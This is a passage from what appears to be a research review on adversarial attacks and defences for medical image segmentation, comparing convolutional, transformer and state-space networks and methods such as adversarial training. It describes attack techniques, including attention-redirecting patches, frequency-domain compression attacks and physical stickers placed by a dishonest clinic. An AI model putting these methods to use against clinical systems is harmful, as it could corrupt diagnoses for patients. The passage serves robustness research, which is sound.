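In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) used this principle to build an attack. Attention compares a feature called the query with other features called keys. The attack places a patch on the image and optimises it so that the patch's key has a large dot product with the queries from all positions. In a controlled calculation, this became easier with more channels, larger learned weights and inputs whose average was far from zero. When the average is far from zero, the queries form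 a cluster, so moving one key towards the cluster increases its dot product with many queries at once.

The same clustering could be a problem for the NLCE. Its averaging is supposed to help because lung positions have similar features, but similar features also produce similar queries, so a key that attracts one lung position would probably attract most of the others. Standard transformers divide the dot product by the square root of the number of channels, which would cut the margin in the 64-channel example from 9.6 to 1.2. The formula in He and colleagues' paper doesn't include this division. Scaling isn't a full defence, because training can enlarge the weights, and Lovisotto and colleagues successfully attacked networks that scale the dot product.

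Lovisotto and colleagues' clearest result for a mixed design comes from DETR, an object detector in which a convolutional network feeds a transformer. A version with a 101-layer ResNet had a mean average precision (a standard detection score) of 54.4 on 100 photographs. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, reduced the score to 31.8 when the attack used an ordinary loss function, and to 2.1 when it also redirected attention. The scores exclude detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the drop came from objects elsewhere in the image. Redirecting attention in the first transformer layer had almost the same effect even when the attack's objective did not include the detector's output.

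The version with a 50-layer ResNet was harder to attack, scoring 53.0 on clean images, 34.9 under the ordinary attack and 21.0 under the combined one. The severity of the weakness therefore varies among networks with attention. The patches could take any pixel value, so they were plainly visible. The experiments covered classification and detection, not segmentation.

Lovisotto and colleagues also explain why an ordinary attack can miss the weakness. In the trained networks they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values being averaged. PGD therefore follows mainly the gradient through the values, almost as if the weights were constant. If the NLCE behaves in the same way, the 2019 test on lungs would barely have tested attacks through the weights, which can do more damage. Repeating the test with an added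 loss term that raises one position's dot products would be a simple way to check.

### Restricting context as a defence

Some researchers have responded to adversarial patches by limiting how much of the surrounding image a network can use, the opposite of what He and colleagues proposed. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) pasted a patch on the corner of photographs so that it touched no object of the kind under attack. The patch covered less than 6% of the image but cut the mean average precision of YOLOv2, a fast object detector, from 76.0 to 55.4. A white patch and a patch of random noise did no harm, so the computed pattern caused the damage.

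Saha and colleagues defended the detector by penalising it during training whenever features outside an object's box influenced its score for that object. They report that this improved robustness. They also tried to narrow the receptive field directly by replacing the later filters with 1 × 1 filters, but accuracy on clean images was poor.

One advantage of a narrow receptive field is that a researcher can count the features a patch can reach. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives the limit along each side of the image as (p + r − 1)/s, rounded up, for a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and a spacing of s pixels between neighbouring fields. In a 256 × 256 image, with a patch of 32 pixels, a field of 17 and a spacing of 8, the patch can corrupt at most 6 of the 32 features along each side, or 36 of the 1,024 in total. If the field is as wide as the image, the patch can corrupt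 them all.

*PatchGuard* (2020) uses small fields in this way to make image classifiers robust to patches. According to the paper, a network whose features each depend on only 17 × 17 pixels can roughly match AlexNet, a much older classifier, on one measure of accuracy. That much context may be enough to name the object in a photograph, but a segmentation network might need information from further away to find a lung border hidden by disease.

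### Comparing overlapping crops

Wide context can also help a defender notice an attack. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) cut random pairs of overlapping crops from an image, segmented each crop separately, and compared the two masks where the crops overlapped. The masks mostly agree on a clean image but often disagree on an attacked one, because the attacker computed the perturbation for the full image and each crop removes a different part of it.

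Xiao and colleagues measured detection with the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of clean and attacked images. With 50 pairs of crops, the AUC was close to 1 against two attacks on street scenes. It remained close to 1 when the attacker knew about the method and attacked a random selection of crops along with the full image. A simpler detector that compared predictions before and after blurring failed against an attacker who took the blurring into account.

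Xiao and colleagues had tested attacks that replace the whole mask, for example with a cartoon cat. Nakka and Salzmann applied the same method to local attacks on FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet:

| Attack | AUC across the four networks |
|---|---|
| Whole image altered, all labels targeted | 0.89–1.00 |
| Universal patch covering 2.3% of the image | 0.65–0.71 |
| All background altered, vehicles and people targeted | 0.57–0.61 |
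| Selected background patches, vehicles and people targeted | 0.50–0.59 |

Detection in the last two rows is close to guessing. When an attack changes only a small part of the mask, many pairs of crops contain few altered labels, and their agreement hides the disagreement elsewhere. In the supplement, detection is better when the attack is cruder, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93 when the background changed by as much as 38 to 102 levels, and 0.85 to 0.99 for patches covering 9% of the image.

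Nakka and Salzmann's own detector compares the features in each layer with typical features for each label. It scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the local attacks in the table. They don't describe an attack designed to evade it, so these scores may overstate how well it works.

Xiao and colleagues avoided small crops because these reduce accuracy even on clean images. In a chest radiograph, a crop that contains one lung but no heart or diaphragm may produce a different outline even without an attack, especially if the network depends heavily on context.

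### Markers, borders and rulers

Medical images have regions where a local perturbation might go unnoticed. A radiograph often has a blank border and a metal letter marking the patient's left or right side. Photographs of skin lesions may include a ruler, a sticker or hair. A person checking the image would look mainly at the lung or the lesion, and fine noise is harder to see among hairs than on smooth skin.

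Distances in a chest radiograph are also short. The 100-pixel distance in the street experiments is about a tenth of the photograph's width. The same share of a 256-pixel JSRT radiograph is 25 pixels, or 35 mm, so a perturbation in the border or beside a marker could well be that close to a lung. If the street results carry over, a network with image-wide context would be more vulnerable to such a perturbation than one with a narrow receptive field.

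The street-scene results may not carry over to medical images. A street scene has many labels and objects that can plausibly appear or vanish, while a chest has two lungs in roughly fixed places. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) notes that attacks on segmentation typically perturb the entire image, and the medical experiments described so far mostly did the same. The closest medical evidence is the heart experiment by Bortsova and colleagues, in which the attack worked only if it could also alter the organ's surroundings. However, the successful noise covered the heart as well, so the attack was not indirect.

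A direct test would compare the same lung network with and without the NLCE. The researcher would perturb only the border, or only the right half of the radiograph, and measure how much of the left lung disappears from the mask. If more of it disappeared with the NLCE, that would mean the block spreads the effect of the attack across the image.

The main reply to this concern is that someone who attacks a hospital's software can usually alter the entire image. A network intruder, or a clinic that submits its own photographs, has little reason to confine the changes to a border or a ruler, because perturbing the organ directly is easier. For such attackers, the important question is whether context makes a whole-image attack harder, and on street scenes it seems to have made it easier.

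Local attacks matter more when the attacker can reach the patient but not the image file. A dishonest clinic could put a printed sticker next to a lesion before taking the photograph. A digital signature would not reveal this, because the camera would sign an image that already contains the sticker. The sticker's pattern would have to survive changes in lighting, focus and camera angle, which Nakka and Salzmann did not test because they altered the image files directly. On a radiograph, the attacker would need an object that absorbs X-rays in a precise pattern, which seems much harder to make than a sticker.

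## Are transformer and state-space networks harder to fool than convolutional ones?

Transformers let distant parts of an image influence each other throughout the network, so they should be harder to fool than convolutional networks if global context protects against adversarial perturbations. In the broadest comparison on medical scans, from 2024, two transformer networks lost less accuracy under attack than two convolutional ones, but most of the difference came from abdominal CT. Networks with state-space layers, a newer way to carry information across an image, had no clear advantage. On everyday photographs, an adversarially trained convolutional network matched a transformer after researchers changed one detail of the convolutional network's design.

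### How attention and state-space layers reach the whole image

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for example of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers, a step called patch embedding. Self-attention then performs the non-local operation on these lists, linking every patch to every other. The NLCEN uses this operation at four places in a convolutional network, whereas a standard transformer uses it in every layer, often 12 times or more.

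Comparing every pair of patches takes a lot of computation for three-dimensional scans, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches. Some transformers therefore compare patches only within small windows and shift the windows between layers, so information spreads across the image gradually.

A state-space layer avoids comparing pairs. It reads the positions one after another and keeps a running memory h:

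hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the feature at position t and yₜ is the output there. If h is a single number and A is 0.9, a feature from 50 positions earlier keeps 0.5% of its strength. If A is 0.99, it keeps 61%. Mamba, the best-known design, computes B, C and the decay rate from the image, so it can retain some features and drop others. In a one-way scan, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so some versions scan in both directions.

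Comparing transformer and state-space networks with convolutional ones tests the value of global context only if the networks are otherwise similar. Transformers are often larger, pretrained on more images, and trained with a different optimiser and heavier data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Any of these differences could affect robustness.

### Six networks on four collections of scans

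In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) removed some of these differences. They trained six networks from scratch with the same optimiser settings and augmentation, on crops of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels (three-dimensional pixels).

U-Net and SegResNet are convolutional. UNETR and SwinUNETR combine a transformer encoder with a convolutional decoder. UNETR's attention covers the whole crop, and SwinUNETR's covers shifted windows. The two UMamba networks add Mamba layers to a convolutional network, UMamba-B at the bottleneck only and UMamba-E throughout the encoder.

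The BTCV dataset has 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled organs, and AbdomenCT-1k has 1,112 abdominal CT scans with the liver, kidneys, spleen and pancreas labelled. ACDC has 150 MRI scans of the heart, and Hecktor has 524 scans of head and neck tumours. None of the datasets includes chest radiographs or skin images.

The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD and CosPGD at a budget of 8 grey levels, with 20 steps for the last two, and an attack on the image's frequencies called VAFA. The table shows Dice scores before and after PGD. The last column averages the loss over all four attacks and all four datasets, in points of 0.01:

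| Network | BTCV | AbdomenCT-1k | Heart (ACDC) | Tumours (Hecktor) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.76 → 0.32 | 0.77 → 0.29 | 0.86 → 0.21 | 0.74 → 0.34 | 42.5 |
| SegResNet | 0.81 → 0.20 | 0.81 → 0.17 | 0.90 → 0.20 | 0.75 → 0.33 | 47.0 |
| UNETR | 0.73 → 0.48 | 0.71 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.22 | 0.72 → 0.35 | 34.2 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.78 → 0.54 | 0.79 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.22 | 0.72 → 0.34 | 36.5 |
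| UMamba-B | 0.78 → 0.30 | 0.81 → 0.18 | 0.88 → 0.25 | 0.73 → 0.34 | 43.8 |
| UMamba-E | 0.77 → 0.30 | 0.78 → 0.24 | 0.81 → 0.25 | 0.72 → 0.34 | 42.4 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. On abdominal CT, the difference under PGD is large. On the heart scans, the transformers' scores fell about 8 points less than the convolutional networks' did, but their clean scores were about 7 points lower, so the two types scored about the same under attack. All six networks scored between 0.20 and 0.25 under attack on the heart and between 0.33 and 0.35 on the tumours.

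Those ranges are probably narrow because PGD had lowered the scores almost as far as it could, so these two datasets cannot show which network is more robust at a budget of 8 levels. If the average counts background as a label, a network that misses both kinds of tumour but gets the background right scores 1/3, or 0.33. With three heart structures and background, the equivalent score is 0.25. Halving the budget to 4 levels barely helps, since the heart scores still lie between 0.22 and 0.30. A budget of 1 level or less might separate the networks.

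The Mamba results are more relevant to the non-local context encoder, which also adds long-range layers to a convolutional network. UMamba-E has such layers at every stage of its encoder but lost about as much under attack as U-Net. The comparison is imperfect because Malik and colleagues did not test the UMamba networks without their Mamba layers, but it gives no sign that long-range layers make a convolutional network much harder to fool.

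The paper's abstract calls the Mamba networks the most vulnerable, yet SegResNet lost the most Dice on average in these white-box attacks. UMamba-B ranks worst on a second measure, the distance between the predicted and true boundaries, but this seems to be due to a typo. SegResNet's boundary distance under CosPGD on BTCV rises by 18.6 in one table and by 88.6 in another. The scores before and after the attack imply 88.6, which would make SegResNet the worst on both measures.

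### How much of the abdominal advantage is real?

On BTCV's abdominal scans, one step of FGSM reduced UNETR's Dice score to 0.51, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.48. The extra steps lowered SegResNet's score much more, from 0.60 to 0.20. Either UNETR has few damaging perturbations within the budget or PGD failed to find them. PGD was more effective on the heart scans, where it lowered SwinUNETR's score from 0.56 after one step to 0.22. Running PGD on the abdominal scans for several hundred steps, with random restarts, would help to show which explanation is right.

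Averaging over four attacks also favours a network that resists some of them. An attacker would use whichever attack does the most damage. By that standard, the transformers' lead over the convolutional networks on BTCV shrinks from about 25 points under PGD to about 6:

| Network | BTCV, worst of four attacks | AbdomenCT-1k, worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SegResNet | 0.20 | 0.17 |
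| UNETR | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| UMamba-B | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| UMamba-E | 0.16 | 0.14 |

None of these networks would be usable under attack. For the transformers, the worst attack was always VAFA, which is not bound by the limit of 8 levels per voxel. The smaller lead therefore shows that the transformers are hard to fool in only one way, but it doesn't prove that PGD missed something.

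On abdominal CT under PGD, SwinUNETR kept a higher score than UNETR, even though SwinUNETR confines attention to windows and UNETR attends to the whole image. This is some evidence against the idea that global context provides the protection, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

### Attacking frequencies instead of pixels

*Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023) introduced the VAFA attack, which resembles JPEG compression. A discrete cosine transform describes a block of the scan as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine grain, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. The attack divides each coefficient by an entry in a table, rounds the result and converts the block back into voxels.

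Suppose two coefficients are 47 and 9, and the table entry for both is 20. Dividing the first by 20 gives 2.35, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by 20 again gives 40. The second becomes 0.45, which rounds to 0, so that wave disappears. Larger entries erase more. The attacker learns the entries that do the most damage, up to a cap that Malik and colleagues set at 30.

The most striking results came from transfer attacks. The table shows the average loss, in Dice points, when the researchers computed an attack on U-Net and used it on the other five networks. The noise column averages all six:

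| Scans | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 43.4 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 1.3 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 49.1 |
| Heart (ACDC) | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 23.3 |
| Tumours (Hecktor) | 2.2 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

On the first three datasets, PGD perturbations harmed a network they weren't made for little more than noise did, while VAFA did much more harm. This difference matters when an intruder in a hospital's computer system lacks the model's weights. Such an intruder may find it easier to degrade a mask with lossy compression than with large pixel changes, although these experiments only lowered the Dice score and did not try to impose a chosen shape.

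It is less clear how adversarial the attack is. On the heart scans, U-Net lost 36 points to a VAFA perturbation computed on U-Net itself, and 31 to 34 points to perturbations computed on the five other networks. If the choice of network hardly matters, the compression may simply be removing information that every network needs. A useful control would apply the same compression with random table entries, or with every entry at the cap.

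Results from the VAFA attack on BTCV give some independent evidence that transformers are harder to fool. Averaged over attacks computed on the five other networks, UNETR lost 26 points and SwinUNETR 33, compared with 39 for U-Net, 45 for SegResNet, and 48 and 55 for the two UMamba networks. Gradient masking cannot explain this ranking, because the attacks did not use the target network's gradients. But if VAFA mostly degrades the image in a general way, the ranking reflects tolerance of poor image quality more than resistance to a worst-case perturbation.

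The frequency results also count against the idea that networks are fragile mainly because they rely on fine texture. When Malik and colleagues kept only some of the frequencies in each VAFA perturbation, the low frequencies caused most of the damage in all six networks. The pattern was similar but weaker for pixel attacks, whose high frequencies also caused noticeable damage on AbdomenCT-1k and ACDC.

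Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on VAFA, present another frequency attack in *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*. It manipulates low, middle and high bands, and they report that it transfers better to unknown networks than pixel-based attacks do, with less computation.

### What happens when the training is matched

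The most careful comparison of transformers and convolutional networks used everyday photographs. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier studies had favoured transformers by comparing them with much smaller convolutional networks that were trained differently. They trained two classifiers of similar size for 100 epochs each, the transformer DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) and the convolutional ResNet-50 (about 25 million), which reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9% respectively.

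AutoAttack combines several attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1, about a quarter of a grey level, the transformer DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and the convolutional ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4 grey levels, both fell to zero. Any protection from attention had disappeared at perturbations well below the sizes that most medical studies use.

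Bai and colleagues then applied adversarial training with a budget of 4 levels. DeiT-S at first seemed to win easily. They traced the difference to the activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to its features between layers. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there. Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth version of the same curve. These are the accuracies after adversarial training:

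| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Changing the activation function closed a nine-point gap without adding attention. This is strong evidence against a general advantage for transformers, at least for classifiers of this size.

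Bai and colleagues matched the training of ResNet and DeiT-S but did not make it identical, because each network failed with some of the other's methods. With the transformer's usual heavy augmentation from the start, adversarially trained DeiT-S kept only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD. It kept about 44% when they introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. When they trained DeiT-S with ResNet's method, it lost 8 points under 100-step PGD. A shared training recipe can therefore handicap one architecture. The scan comparison used a shared recipe, which may not have suited UNETR, since it had the lowest clean score on three of the four datasets.

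Patches gave a similar result. When textured patches covered up to 10% of the photograph, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. DeiT-S's training had included CutMix images, in which a rectangle from one photograph covers part of another. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, it scored 49.1%.

The transformer still did better on unusual images that nobody had attacked, such as blurred, noisy or foggy photographs. It led by about 9 or 10 points on two such tests and 5 on a third, and Bai and colleagues found that self-attention accounted for most of this lead. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that a ResNet with stronger convolution layers could match DeiT on clean images but remained much less robust on unusual ones. *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2021) questions whether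 the advantage holds in some cases involving convolutional networks that had been pretrained and then fine-tuned.

If attention helps with degraded images but not with worst-case perturbations, that would help explain why the transformers tolerated VAFA's compression better on BTCV. Their large lead under PGD on abdominal CT would still need an explanation.

### Transformers on skin and retinal images

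A recent study of skin images ranks the architectures the other way round. Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, trained three classifiers to distinguish five skin conditions and attacked them with PGD:

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 94.4% | 27.6% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 81.6% |
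| VGG16 (convolutional) | 84.0% | 54.4% | 82.6% |

Sadik and colleagues attribute the fall in the transformer's score to global attention, and the better scores of the other two networks to local features. The experiment can't support this explanation. They describe generating perturbations for the transformer and testing whether they transfer to convolutional networks. If the middle column was produced that way, the transformer faced a white-box attack while the others faced only a transfer attack. The figures are consistent with this, since Finlayson and colleagues found in 2018 that white-box PGD reduced a convolutional skin classifier to zero accuracy. The paper's text also gives no perturbation budget.

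In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) altered images until the features inside the network matched those of an image with a different diagnosis. On one set of retinal photographs, changing pixels by at most 0.02 (about 5 grey levels, if the scale runs from 0 to 1) cut a transformer's accuracy from 81.3% to about 5 or 6%. On another set, accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 27%. The transformer's attention to the whole retina did not keep its features stable.

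Their figures for skin are harder to trust. They report that the accuracy of MedViT, a network with both convolutional and transformer layers, fell by 22.8 points to 51.5% with a maximum change of 0.10, and that the network gave 73.5% of the attacked images the label of the target image. The targets were supposed to have different labels from the originals, so MedViT could have classified no more than 26.5% of the same images correctly. The two reported percentages presumably describe different samples. Shams and colleagues had no convolutional network for comparison, so their results show that medical transformers are fragile, but not whether they are more or less fragile than convolutional networks.

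### Models that take a prompt

The largest segmentation networks are now promptable, meaning a user indicates what to outline with a click, a box or a phrase. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) processes the image with a transformer, and a smaller part of the network combines the result with the prompt. MedSAM is SAM fine-tuned on 1.57 million pairs of medical images and masks. If robustness came from combining global attention with very large training sets, these models should be robust.

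An attacker might not know where the user will click, but *Robust SAM* shows that this is a limited obstacle. It presents an attack on SAM and SAM 2 that transfers better across types of prompt than earlier attacks did. This is plausible because SAM processes the image before the prompt has any influence, so a perturbation that corrupts the image features can spoil the mask for many different clicks. The paper also offers a defence based on fine-tuning.

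MedSAM may have trouble even without an attacker. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) describes it as fragile to variations in image quality, such as noise, blur and compression artefacts. Attention seemed to help with this kind of ordinary degradation in the photograph experiments.

The best evidence that large-scale training makes networks harder to fool comes from SAM-Med3D, a promptable model for three-dimensional scans. Malik and colleagues tested it with attacks computed on the six smaller networks. When they used U-Net to compute the attack on BTCV, SAM-Med3D scored 0.73 under PGD, which hardly affected it, and 0.66 under VAFA. The gap was 7 points, whereas VAFA had lowered the other networks' scores by an average of 43. On the heart scans the gap was 13 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this resilience to the model's training on large datasets.

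However, promptable models also have the advantage of a prompt that marks roughly where the organ is, and an attack on the image doesn't change that prompt. An ordinary segmentation network has to find the organ in the altered scan. Malik and colleagues also used only transfer attacks on SAM-Med3D, so their results don't show how well it resists an attacker who has its weights. A fair test would compute the attack on SAM-Med3D itself and give a convolutional network the same click prompt as an extra input.

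The main medical results for text-prompted models come from Budathoki and Dhakal, who found that PGD sharply reduced CLIPSeg's accuracy on heart ultrasound but not on skin lesions. The result at their largest perturbation budget confirms that the attack on skin was weak. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 allowed PGD to turn every photograph the same uniform grey, yet the average Dice score was still 0.83.

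Budathoki and Dhakal also searched for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that would work on many medical images, but did not find one. Given the quality of their attacks, this is weak evidence that no such pattern exists. They kept most of CLIPSeg's pretrained weights and trained only small added layers, so this is another case where extensive pretraining did not prevent a collapse under attack. They did not test a convolutional network trained on the same images, so we cannot tell whether the transformer encoders helped or hurt.

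### Attention, patches or training?

Malik and colleagues trained all six networks from scratch with the same augmentation, so neither pretraining nor differences in augmentation can explain the transformers' lead on abdominal CT. The shared training recipe may still have affected the networks differently. A network that fits the training scans less closely might be less sensitive to small changes. UNETR's low scores on clean scans are compatible with this explanation, but SwinUNETR's are not, because it outscored U-Net on both abdominal datasets before and after the attack.

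Patch embedding could also help, because a first layer that summarises a large block of voxels at once may largely cancel out random fine-grained noise. An attacker can get around this by matching the signs of the perturbation to those of the first layer's weights, as in the linear account of adversarial examples. In their standard forms, UNETR starts from blocks of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels and SwinUNETR from blocks of 2 × 2 × 2, yet their performance fell by nearly the same amount under PGD on BTCV.

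The remaining explanations are attention itself, an attack that was too weak, or some other difference in design, such as the activation function that mattered so much on photographs. The lead appeared on the scans with the most organs in a stable arrangement, where context should help most, which supports the attention explanation. The heart also has a stable arrangement, but PGD damaged all six networks too much on the heart scans for any benefit to show.

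An experiment could separate these explanations by training three versions of SwinUNETR: one with attention over the whole crop, one with attention only within small windows, and one with convolutions instead of attention. All three would have the same patch embedding, activation function and number of parameters. If the first version had the highest Dice score on abdominal CT after several hundred steps of PGD, that would be much better evidence that global context improves robustness than any comparison between published networks.

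## How do adversarial training, filtering and certified defences compare with context?

Global context defends a network by changing its architecture. Adversarial training instead changes the images the network learns from, filtering cleans each image before it reaches the network, and certified defences add random noise to many copies of the image and choose each label by a vote among the resulting predictions. Adversarial training has the best record under attack in medical segmentation. Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but so far only for tiny perturbations. None of the experiments in this section includes the non-local context encoder, so it can only be compared with these defences indirectly.

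### Adversarial training as two nested problems

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss for the current weights θ. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice the training program runs PGD for K steps on each batch of images, then updates the weights once using the perturbed images.

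Adversarial training with PGD takes more computation than ordinary training because each PGD step needs its own gradient calculation. With K = 10 steps, every weight update takes 11 gradient calculations instead of one. The protection also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. If that attack is weak, the network may learn to resist it without becoming harder to fool with other attacks.

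Training only on attacked images tends to lower accuracy on clean ones, so many versions use both. Ma and Liang (2022), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, averaged the two losses:

L = ½ [L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + δ), y)]

They trained nnU-Net, a program that configures a U-Net automatically for each dataset, on MRI scans of the heart, the prostate and the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain. They then ran white-box PGD for 100 steps with L2 budgets. The hippocampus results are the most informative because that test set has 35 scans, compared with three for the heart and five for the prostate. These are Dice scores averaged over slices:

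| Training | Clean | Attack budget 2 | Attack budget 6 | Attack budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.759 | 0.522 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 0.751 | 0.662 | 0.419 | 0.175 |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.564 | 0.421 |
| Adversarial, budget 15 | 0.711 | 0.676 | 0.594 | 0.483 |
| Adaptive budget | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.675 | 0.558 |

When adversarial training uses a fixed budget, a larger budget gives more protection against strong attacks but lowers accuracy on clean scans. On the hippocampus, the loss is only about 5 points at most. On the prostate, training at a budget of 40 cut the clean score from 0.742 to 0.615, a loss that would affect every patient, and the network still scored only 0.309 under an attack of the same size.

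The time for one pass through training rose 11- to 23-fold, from 10 to 114 seconds on the hippocampus and from 20 to 465 seconds on the prostate. A hospital would need this extra time only when training the network, which then runs as fast as before.

Some of the perturbations are larger than Ma and Liang suggest when they call them very small at each pixel. nnU-Net normally rescales MRI scans so that their intensities have a standard deviation of 1. If the budgets use that scale, a perturbation with an L2 size of 10 would change a typical pixel in a 56 × 40 hippocampus slice by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The strongest attack on the much larger heart slices would change a typical pixel by a twentieth of a standard deviation.

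A shorter attack, iterative FGSM with 10 steps, left the undefended hippocampus network with a Dice score of 0.387 at a budget of 10, while PGD left it with 0.002.

### A separate budget for each image

The last row of the table is Ma and Liang's own method, which gives every training image its own budget, starting small. After each attack, the program compares the loss on the attacked image with a threshold taken from a well-trained network's losses on clean images. If the loss is below the threshold, the image can evidently tolerate a larger perturbation, so its budget grows by a fixed step (0.5 for the hippocampus). Otherwise the program resets the budget to the midpoint between its current value and the actual size of the perturbation. An image with a clear boundary can therefore end up with a larger budget than one where the organ is barely visible.

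The adaptive method beat ordinary training on all three organs, even on clean scans. Ma and Liang conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness can disappear for this task.

I would not rely heavily on that conclusion because of how Ma and Liang scored the clean scans. On the heart, the slice-averaged score rose from 0.795 to 0.915, a very large gain for a mature program like nnU-Net. But the ordinary network already scored 0.92 when they pooled all the voxels instead of averaging over slices. A slice that shows a sliver of the heart counts as much in the average as one through its middle, so a few stray pixels at the ends of the organ can lower the score a great deal. The adaptive network may mostly have learned to avoid those pixels. Ma and Liang also chose the heart step size using a single validation scan. The gains under attack are much larger than I would expect scoring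 to explain, at least on the hippocampus, and they persisted when the attack ran for 100 steps.

One of their side experiments compared two losses on the same architecture, a U-Net that locates 19 landmarks on skull radiographs. None of the studies of segmentation attacks described earlier made such a comparison. At an L2 budget of 2, the average error was 38.9 mm with the original pixel-wise term and 32.8 mm when a Dice loss replaced it. Adversarial training at a budget of 1 had a much larger effect, reducing the error to 2.5 mm.

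Ma and Liang did not test He and colleagues' encoder, but dismiss it in passing as a defence that works only for very limited network structures. That seems unfair, since He and colleagues reported gains after inserting it into five different networks.

### Cheaper training on ten tasks

A tenfold increase in training time can rule out adversarial training for three-dimensional scans. *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* used a shortcut called "Free" adversarial training. One backward pass can supply the gradients for both the weights and the image. Ordinary adversarial training uses only one of them per pass, while the free version uses both to update the weights and the perturbation at once. It also replays each batch so that the perturbation can build up. The study used five replays and a budget of 8 grey levels to fine-tune networks already trained on clean scans.

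The benefit was greatest for large structures, such as the liver, and for well-defined ones, such as the left atrium of the heart. Tumours and other small targets gained less. This is a drawback in medicine, because outlining a tumour wrongly usually does more harm than making the same mistake with the liver.

The study's network, ROG, also takes in wider context. It passes features back and forth between four scales, which enlarges its receptive field while keeping fine detail. It was still clearly vulnerable when trained only on clean scans, and it was adversarial training that made it more robust. Like the transformers that did well against attacks on photographs, ROG uses a smooth activation function, which the team chose because smooth gradients help adversarial training.

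Without attack, ROG's average Dice score on the benchmark's own test scans was 0.69, compared with 0.75 for nnU-Net, which combines several models. ROG has only 2.6 million parameters, which may explain part of the difference.

ROG's advantage over nnU-Net is probably real, but its scores under attack are likely to be too high because the attacks may have been too weak. The study adapted AutoAttack's four attacks from classification to segmentation. Its main experiments ran the gradient-based attacks for five steps, with up to 20 in a supplementary test. Attacks of 10 steps had already made the adversarially trained DDC-AT look far more robust than it was. One of the four attacks, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, found no damaging perturbations, and the researchers suspect that its formula does not suit segmentation.

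### Attention, wavelets and adversarial training on the same nodules

*Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (November 2025) allows a more direct comparison, because it attacks networks with and without wide context and also trains two of them adversarially. It covers lung nodules on CT, thyroid nodules on ultrasound and liver tumours on MRI. These are its Dice scores:

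| Network | Lung nodules, clean | Lung nodules, L-infinity | Lung nodules, L2 | Thyroid, L-infinity | Liver, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.867 | 0.376 | 0.769 | 0.376 | 0.218 |
| U-Net with attention gates | 0.869 | 0.534 | 0.793 | 0.336 | 0.283 |
| VM-UNet (Mamba layers) | 0.847 | 0.386 | 0.648 | 0.465 | 0.179 |
| Wavelet method | 0.873 | 0.695 | 0.822 | 0.654 | 0.488 |
| U-Net, adversarial training | – | 0.763 | 0.837 | – | – |
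| Wavelet method, adversarial training | – | 0.871 | 0.872 | – | – |

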